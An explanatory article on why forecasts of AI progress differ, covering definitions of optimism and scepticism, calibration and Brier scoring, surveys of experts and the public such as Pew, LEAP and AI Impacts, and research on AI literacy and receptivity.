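# Why people disagree about how fast AI will progress: familiarity with AI methods, scepticism and overconfidence

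## What people disagree about, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s, and today they disagree widely, even when they build the same kind of system. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the laboratory Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to Mint's profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Others define it differently, and the forecast date depends on the definition. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told a Paris audience in September 2026 that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots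 such as ChatGPT, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

People commonly give three explanations for this disagreement: optimists know only one kind of AI and therefore overrate it, people in general are overconfident about progress, and scepticism about AI is seldom well calibrated. These explanations are plausible, but they cannot be tested as stated because "optimist", "overconfident" and "sceptic" each have more than one meaning.

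### Four beliefs that people call optimism

Someone called an AI optimist may believe that capabilities will grow fast, that AI will spread through the economy fast, that the outcome will be good, or that present methods are enough to reach AGI. Many people hold several of these beliefs, but none implies another. In the narrow sense, optimism about progress is only the expectation that capabilities will grow fast, whether or not that growth is welcome. Scepticism means giving a claim about AI less credence than its proponents do, so a person can doubt one of the four claims and believe the rest.

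Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, draw the clearest distinction between AI's capabilities and its economic effects. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI's effects will arrive slowly "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They argue that benefits and harms appear when people use AI, and that many steps separate a new capability from its use. Narayanan's slides on the same thesis, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list four steps: a new method (the language model), a product built on it (a code editor with AI inside), early adoption by individuals, and adaptation, when habits and organisations change around the product. Even when a company releases a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, almost none of this adaptation may have happened.

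Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption is stronger than the rest. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But that use rose sharply with GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, so the earlier figure is weak evidence of a lasting barrier. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis is stronger evidence. It went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, though several generations of models have come out since. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are not AI sceptics. They compare AI to electricity, and they say that a disappointing new model should not persuade anyone of their view, since their argument never depended on capabilities stalling.

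In *AI in 2026*, an outlook for the venture-capital firm Sequoia, Cahn predicted the reverse combination, with delays in the building of data centres and the arrival of AGI but a "relentless rise" in adoption. This is only one investor's opinion, but the predictions are consistent, because businesses can spend years finding uses for the models they already have.

Whether fast progress would be good is a separate matter, and some of the people who expect the most from AI also fear it the most. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) cites Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who claimed that staff there "earnestly believe [AI] could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleagues may see it differently, but anyone who holds that fear must also expect very fast progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was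 more measured when an interviewer asked him, in a conversation with Hassabis that the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, whether humanity would get through this period without destroying itself. Amodei said that people could address the risk if they worked together, but that something could go wrong if developers built the systems poorly or raced ahead without guardrails.

LeCun holds the opposite combination of views. He is sceptical about present methods and optimistic about the outcome, or at least unafraid of it. He told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. This is partly because he thinks LLMs are too limited to endanger humanity.

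Hassabis expects AGI soon but isn't sure that present methods will get there. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said he was "pretty sure" that today's main techniques would be part of an AGI, but put the odds that one or two big ideas were still missing at about 50-50. He named continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, yet expected AGI around 2030. In December 2025 he had put AGI five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Such a forecast makes sense only if he expects researchers to find any missing idea quickly.

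A person can also think that present methods are sufficient but that progress will be slow. In a discussion with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan suggests that the outside world limits the pace of development. Developers have to see a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent fail in real use before they can correct the failures. This takes time, and customers may not want products tested on them. The argument doesn't assume that today's methods lack an essential idea, so a person could accept all of it and still believe that those methods will eventually reach AGI.

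The distinctions also matter for scoring forecasts, because a single verdict on whether someone was "right about AI" can hide successes on one kind of question and failures on another. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects very fast progress, published an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most of his outlook, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. Kokotajlo has conceded that the social predictions mostly missed.

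### The main families of AI methods

People who complain that optimists know only one kind of AI assume that the kinds can be listed. Researchers call these kinds paradigms, meaning families of methods that share basic assumptions.

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, which a program manipulates by logic or search. For example, a planner for a delivery robot has a list of possible actions, with the preconditions and effects of each, and searches for a sequence that delivers the parcel. Expert systems, the rule-based programs that many companies bought in the 1980s, are also symbolic AI. People can read the reasoning of such a program, but somebody has to write the rules.

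Statistical machine learning replaces most of those rules with numbers that an algorithm fits to data. The designers of an early spam filter chose the features, such as how often certain words appear, and the algorithm learned from examples how much weight to give each feature. Decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines are standard tools of this kind.

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers to learn features directly from raw data. LeCun built one influential design, the convolutional neural network, in the late 1980s (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), but deep learning became the dominant paradigm only from about 2012. An LLM is a deep-learning model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of the improvement in LLMs has come from scaling, which means using more computing power, data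 and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

Neuro-symbolic hybrids combine a neural network with an explicit procedure. For example, the network might propose the next line of a proof while a symbolic program checks that it follows from the earlier ones. The category's boundary is vague, and some researchers include AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat a top-ranked Go player in 2016. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and a search procedure to work through their consequences. Hassabis said in April that DeepMind was revisiting such search methods for use with today's large models.

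How LeCun should be counted depends on how broadly one defines an approach to AI. His company is building "world models" on a design called the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An LLM predicts the next word, whereas JEPA builds an internal representation of its surroundings and is meant to anticipate how they will change. JEPA is still a neural network, so if all neural networks count as one approach, LeCun works within the dominant approach and doubts only its most successful product, the LLM. If LLMs and JEPA count as separate approaches, he knows both and prefers the less popular one. Anyone testing whether familiarity with several methods changes people's forecasts therefore has to settle the classification before counting how many methods each person knows.

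### Calibration, overconfidence and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster is overconfident if their probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, or their ranges narrower, than their record justifies. For example, if someone gives an 80% range for the date of each of ten milestones, about eight of the dates should fall within their ranges. If only four do, the ranges were too narrow.

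In ordinary speech, "overconfident about AI" means expecting too much of it. In the technical sense, a person who gives a milestone a 2% chance can be just as overconfident as one who gives it 98%, because the two claims are equally strong.

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of this kind comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for the United States Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no questions, the modern form is

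BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared error. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time), and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Brier himself added up the errors for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones.

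Suppose a sceptic gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance of happening by a set date, and four happen. Each milestone that happened adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total, and each that did not adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The score is the average, (4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.33. A forecaster who said 40% for each would have got a better score of (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24. The sceptic was cautious about AI but still miscalibrated, and would have done better by saying 50% for every milestone, which scores 0.25.

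| Probability given to each of the ten milestones | Brier score if four happen |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.49 |

If 40% of the events happen, an optimist who said 70% for each gets the same Brier score as a sceptic who said 10%. When a forecaster gives every event the same probability p, and a share q of the events happens, the score equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term, 0.24 here, depends only on the events. The second is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.09 for both forecasters because each was wrong by 30 points. The formula also shows why the score is hard to game, since someone who believes an event has probability q gets the best expected score by saying q. Brier made this point to weather forecasters, warning that a man who puts down only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself" if he lacks the skill to justify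 them.

Accuracy requires calibration, but also the ability to tell which events are more likely than others. The forecaster who said 40% ten times was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which four milestones would be reached. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The actual forecaster could partly tell the wet occasions from the dry ones and scored 0.19.

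Luck also makes forecasts hard to judge, because AI milestones are not independent. One better model can pass several of them in the same month, so ten related forecasts may carry little more information than two or three separate ones. If ten milestones were independent and each really had a 10% chance, four or more would happen only about 1.3% of the time, and a sceptic who had given those odds could hardly blame chance for such a result. When the milestones are related, chance is a more plausible explanation.

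The question must also have a clear answer. Hassabis gave no probability for his forecast of two to three years, and it can be marked right or wrong only if people agree on what counts as the full cognitive range of a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will necessarily know, even afterwards, whether AGI has been achieved. Forecasts about test scores or dated events are much easier to mark, but people who do well on them may not be as good at forecasting AGI.

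### The three explanations as testable claims

According to the narrow-knowledge explanation, people who know only one AI paradigm expect faster progress than people who know several. If so, specialists in deep learning alone should give earlier dates in a survey than colleagues who have also worked with symbolic or statistical methods, and teaching people about other methods should make them expect slower progress. The teaching experiment would be better evidence, because the survey could show a selection effect if people who already expect great things of deep learning choose to study nothing else. Hassabis fits the claim poorly because he has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of combining neural networks with search, but a single case can't refute a claim about averages.

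According to the overconfidence explanation, people predict faster progress than occurs. If this is right, milestones should tend to arrive later than forecasters said, and events they gave a 70% chance should happen clearly less than 70% of the time. Milestones that keep arriving early would count against it. Evidence of overconfidence in the technical sense is not enough to support this explanation, because forecasters can be too certain of their predictions while being too optimistic no more often than too pessimistic. Forecasts could also be too high for adoption and too low for capability.

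One explanation for the disagreement is that good scepticism is rare, which here means that few people are both sceptical and calibrated. Testing this requires numerical forecasts from sceptics, because we can't score someone who only says that a claim is hype. We also need to check whether sceptics are calibrated less often than optimists. If calibration is rare among people of every opinion, the claim is true, but we learn nothing about scepticism in particular from it.

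The claim that most forecasts of AI progress are too high is also hard to reconcile with the claim that well-calibrated sceptics are rare. If most forecasts are too high, people who give lower numbers should tend to be closer to the truth, and well-calibrated sceptics should be fairly easy to find. Both claims can be true only if most sceptics go too low. In the example of the ten milestones, most forecasters would say 70%, most sceptics would say 10%, and hardly anyone would give a number near 40%.

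## What the public and AI experts expect

When researchers put the same questions to the public and to AI experts, the public usually expects less progress. Some public expectations are still high, which is consistent with the idea that people in general overrate the pace of AI. For example, about two in five American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But anyone who attributes high expectations to ignorance has to explain why experts, who are better informed, usually expect more progress than the public does.

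### Expected benefits

The best-known comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Pew chose its experts from authors and presenters at recent AI conferences who lived in the United States. These people work on AI, but writing or presenting a conference paper is not evidence of skill at forecasting.

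According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. A negative effect was expected by 35% of adults and 15% of experts, and most of the rest expected equal good and bad or weren't sure. The 56% figure depends partly on the balance of men and women in the sample. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect, so with equal numbers of each the total would have been about 50%.

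These answers show whether people expect AI to be beneficial, not how fast they expect it to progress. Many of the adults who expected a negative effect may think that AI will become very capable, since 64% of all adults expected it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of experts.

On the Pew questions more closely related to AI capability, experts expected more than the public in some cases and less in others. Experts were much more likely than adults to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and to think it very likely that AI will make people more productive (74% against 17%). The public had higher expectations that AI will be able to think on its own within 20 years: 40% of adults thought it would, while 48% of experts called it unlikely. Some of those experts may doubt that a machine can think at all, however capable it is.

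### Expected speed

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source on speed. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and score predictions, started it in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The same questions went to 60 superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

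Each month the institute asks panellists for numerical forecasts and tells them in advance how it will settle each question. It ties part of their pay to accuracy, using scoring rules like Brier's. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median member of the public spent 29 minutes.

By the institute's count, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. The rest showed no clear difference.

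| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars by the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches the printing press or the Industrial Revolution | 32% | 22% |

The first three rows give each group's median forecast, and the last gives an average. The groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert would give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public 16% more often than chance. If chance means half the time, that is about 58 times in 100. Experts also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium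 Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

The way the institute asked its questions may explain some of the public's caution. Panellists saw background information and past values with each question. For example, before forecasting the share of work hours assisted by AI, they read that it was currently 2%, although a later version of the same source suggests about 4%. People with no firm opinion may have stayed near the 2% they were shown. Careless answers are another possible cause, so Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

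The members of the public on the panel are also unusual, because most of them had taken part in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population, but this can't correct for unmeasured interest in AI. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive effect over 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults in Pew's 2024 survey. Experts' answers were almost identical in the two surveys, at 57.5% and 56%. Opinion may have changed in between, but if the panel's public is more positive about AI than most Americans, the real gap between the public and experts in expected speed could be wider than LEAP suggests.

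Superforecasters are sometimes even more cautious than the public. The median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with the public's 12%. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter's account of a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and others, reports that superforecasters also thought rapid progress by 2030 somewhat less likely than both the public and the AI experts did.

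A large minority of Americans expect rapid AI progress, even though the typical American expects less than the typical expert. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap*, a report by the AI company Anthropic, that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 91% of Anthropic's staff. The public survey covered 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, and a repeat survey in September put the share at 44%. Anthropic sells AI and benefits from high expectations, but the polling firm Morning Consult ran the public survey.

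### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that included a question on AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

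Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then gave a date, assuming this happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, but a date of 2047.

Someone who held all the median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), because the 50% figure for that year depends on the assumption. The chance would reach 50% only around 2057, roughly halfway between the 2050 and 2065 dates, and would be just 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because the medians need not come from the same expert. Most of the panel would regard Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 as too early, though he defines AGI differently.

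The expected date may be much earlier under a less demanding definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The percentages deserve little weight because the sample is so small, but respondents who think AGI already exists are probably not applying LEAP's test of every non-physical occupation.

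The public and the experts had similar expectations for the near future. The institute asked about a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks the systems can complete. For the end of 2026, the median member of the public expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3 hours, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. The groups disagreed much more about when the figure would reach 8 hours. Experts said 2030, superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

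The public also raised its expectations less than the experts and superforecasters did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

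### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's most disputed question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between them. When the institute released its paper in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

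But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that a predicted vote share is different from a probability.

Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so sees no chance that most panellists will choose it. A second expert sees a 30% chance of a boom, after which 70% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and a 70% chance of no boom, in which case only 3% would. The second expert's average prediction is also about 23% (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 3), even though this expert sees a 30% chance that most panellists will choose the rapid scenario, so the published average doesn't show which of these views experts hold.

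The institute corrected the paper's wording. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post on the forum, the paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also objected that the slow scenario already required a lot of progress, including household robots that can unload a dishwasher, and that panellists had no option for a future in which AI hardly improves. The correction doesn't address this. One of the paper's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is reasonable, but it means the 28% for "slow" can include both steady improvement and a complete stall. The comparison between experts and the public doesn't depend on this question, since most of LEAP's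 forecasts are of measurable quantities.

### How wording changes the date

The longest series of surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Researchers were asked when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

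A second question asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. The researchers put the second milestone 69 years after the first, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The same kind of gap appears in every round.

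| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well choose a later date.

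Grace and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. They gave half of the respondents a set of future years and asked how likely the milestone was by each one. They gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. For HLMI, the first group reached a 50% chance 34 years ahead, and the second reached it 17 years ahead. Because respondents were assigned at random, the format probably caused this 17-year difference, which is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023.

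No single date from these surveys therefore deserves much confidence, whether 2047 or 2116. The change in forecasts over time is better evidence, because AI Impacts kept the main questions nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers moved both dates much earlier.

The 2024 figures come from a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its invitation list. If these researchers expect faster progress than their colleagues in universities, the survey's forecast dates are later than those the field as a whole would give.

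Other gaps in the sample could make the dates too early. Murphy and colleagues note that people who answered the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and that such people tended to expect HLMI sooner. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. In 2023, seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was, but that question is about harm, not speed. None of these breakdowns separates people who know one AI paradigm from people who know several, so they can't be used to test the narrow-knowledge explanation.

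### Does optimism lead people into AGI research?

People who work specifically on AGI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, or at least they did in the past. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, last updated in 2020, sorts statements about human-level AI by who made them, using a dataset compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Each prediction is recorded as the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2031 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else.

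The most optimistic AGI researchers expected human-level AI only about five years earlier than the most optimistic people elsewhere in AI, but the least optimistic AGI researchers expected it at least 60 years earlier than their counterparts. Both groups included people who expected it soon, but AGI researchers were much less likely to predict very distant dates.

A selection effect would produce this pattern. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts points out that such a process can make a field too optimistic even if nobody starts out biased. Suppose AGI is really 40 years away, and students' guesses are spread evenly between 10 and 70 years, so that their average guess is correct. If only students who guess less than 30 years go into AGI research, the average guess in the field will be 20 years, half the true figure.

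The same pattern could have other causes. Working on AGI might persuade doubters, or the doubters might leave. AGI researchers might also know something others don't, in which case their earlier dates would be better informed rather than biased. The data also have problems. People made the predictions over at least 12 years, so some had seen more progress than others, and those who publish a date may differ from those who don't.

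More recent evidence on people close to the technology is mixed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading AI companies. But in LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panellists worked for one of five leading AI companies when the panel launched, which is too few to show much about those companies' staff. Comparing broad professions could also easily hide a difference between people who work on AGI and people who don't.

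Anthropic's staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now, according to an Anthropic survey reported in TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. About a quarter of each group thinks a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff think AI will be able to do this in 2027, against 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to the models explained this gap, the two groups should also disagree about the present. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because staff who have watched several generations of models improve from inside the company may know more about the rate of progress without rating today's models any higher.

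People who use AI also tend to expect more of it. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% think it will be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never tried it. The tasks range from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Experience may have raised users' expectations, or people who already expected a lot may have been the first to try it. Use alone doesn't explain the views of Anthropic's staff, 96% of whom expect AI to manage at least seven of the tasks. They also differ from other users in where they chose to work, what they see there and what their colleagues believe, and a single survey can't separate these influences.

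To separate these explanations, researchers would need forecasts from before people enter the field. They could ask a large group of computer science students when they expect AGI, then repeat the question every year as some go into AGI research. If future AGI researchers already gave earlier dates as students, selection would explain at least part of the difference. If they began with the same dates as everyone else and moved to earlier ones only after starting the work, the work or the people around them would be the more likely cause. The researchers would also have to follow those who left, because a field can become more optimistic without anyone changing their mind if its sceptics quit. Scoring the forecasts against what happens would help show whether insiders have better information, since better information should make their forecasts more accurate.

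Even this would leave some doubt, because people who choose AGI research may be those who would have become more optimistic anyway. Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers, but they can randomly choose who learns how AI works.

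## Experiments on AI literacy and enthusiasm for AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Most people they surveyed expected the opposite. In each of four groups, including business students and users of the social network X, between 64% and 74% thought that people who know more about AI are keener to use it. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

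The researchers measured what people already knew about AI, rather than teaching them about it, and willingness to use AI is not a forecast of progress. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that ignorance makes people optimistic about AI.

### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

Tully and colleagues define AI literacy as objective knowledge of AI, and receptivity as a person's inclination to use it. They made two multiple-choice tests of literacy. The first has 25 questions, which they chose from 47 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. It covers technical terms, but also online privacy and American law on medical records. They used Claude and ChatGPT to write the second test's 17 questions to match a published list of skills. It tests whether people know, for example, that a basic calculator doesn't use AI and that supervised learning needs labelled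 data.

Neither test measures whether someone knows several AI paradigms, so a person who had only worked with neural networks could get nearly full marks. The correct answer to one question, about a common way to represent knowledge in AI, is neural networks. A specialist in symbolic AI might have preferred rules or logic, but neither was an option.

The first study compared AI literacy and receptivity to AI across 27 countries. It measured literacy with a "talent" score that combines AI-related job titles, programming activity and coursework, and receptivity with a late-2021 Ipsos survey in which adults agreed or disagreed with four statements about AI products. Countries with lower talent scores tended to be more receptive. If one country had twice the talent score of another, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower on average, or a little under 4 points lower after adjusting for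 life expectancy, education and income. The talent score depends heavily on how many specialists a country has, so it is a poor measure of what the people in the Ipsos survey knew.

The other six studies tested individuals. In five of them, all participants answered the same questions about using AI.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Literacy test | Change in receptivity per correct answer | Variation explained |
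|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | 25 questions | −0.05 | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | 17 questions | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | 25 questions | −0.10 | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI products (1 to 7) | 17 questions | −0.04 | 0.5% |
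| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | 25 questions | −0.05 | 4% |

The last column gives the squared correlation, calculated from each published test statistic. In the study with the strongest link, people who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings one point lower, on average, on a seven-point scale. In the study with the weakest link, literacy accounted for almost none of the differences between people. Many people don't follow the trend, including knowledgeable people who are keen to use AI and people who know little about it and are not keen.

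The link also depends on the kind of AI. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data from the 401 online workers and confirmed the overall result. The paper then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps). For those four, the estimated chance of never having used a given tool was 50% for people with very low literacy scores and 82% for people with very high ones. For writing assistants, the figures were 27% and 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

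Inouzhe Valdes did find a link between low literacy and frequent use of writing assistants when using the original paper's control variables instead, so the study doesn't rule one out. The split by type of tool was also not preregistered. Still, disagreements about AI progress are mostly about LLMs, and the evidence in this study that less knowledgeable people use AI more is weakest for LLM products.

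### Does AI seem magical to people who know less about it?

Tully and colleagues attribute their result to how AI appears to people who don't understand it. AI systems now write funny stories and sympathetic messages, which people used to think required a sense of humour or real feeling. People who don't know how a program does this may find it magical, feel awe and want to use it, while those who know that it relies on patterns in its training data are less impressed.

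To test this, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. To measure how magical AI seemed to the 1,006 US adults, they asked them how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that AI seems like wizardry. This magic rating fell by an estimated 0.09 with each additional correct answer on AI literacy. The researchers then estimated how receptivity changed with the magic rating among people of equal literacy. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the link between literacy and receptivity explained by the magic rating. Repeating the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data gave a 95% range of −0.03 to −0.01 for the indirect effect.

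The total link in that study was −0.10, so seeing AI as magical accounted for only about a tenth to a third of it. The result was stronger in the study of 1,000 online participants, where the path from literacy through seeing AI as magical and then feeling awe ranged from −0.05 to −0.02, about as large as the total link of −0.04. This can happen when other influences work in the opposite direction. In this study, people with higher literacy scores also thought AI was more capable and feared it less, both of which could make someone more willing to use it.

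Mediation analysis can't rule out that people call AI magical because they already enjoy using it. A better test would be to change how magical AI seems and check whether the link between literacy and willingness to use AI changes too. Tully and colleagues tried something close to this in a supplementary experiment. 1,032 people read a description of AI music that stressed either wonder or efficiency, then said how likely they were to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. The correlation between literacy and willingness was −0.12 in the wonder group and −0.06 in the efficiency group. A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the researchers overstate the result when they call it "directional evidence".

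A test of moderation, meaning whether the link between AI literacy and preference for AI changes with the situation, was more successful. In the last study, 1,006 people rated either ten tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as inventing a fusion dish that represents a culture, or ten similar tasks that don't, such as scaling up a recipe to feed 75 to 100 people. Each extra correct answer on the literacy test lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points for tasks that seem to need human qualities and raised it by 0.08 points for the others.

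Because the researchers decided which tasks each person saw, the kind of task probably caused the link to reverse. But the results don't show that literacy causes reluctance, since the researchers didn't assign people's literacy. Among the 401 online workers, for example, those with higher literacy scores also had more general knowledge and were more often men. The link remained when the researchers controlled for these differences, but they could only control for what they had measured.

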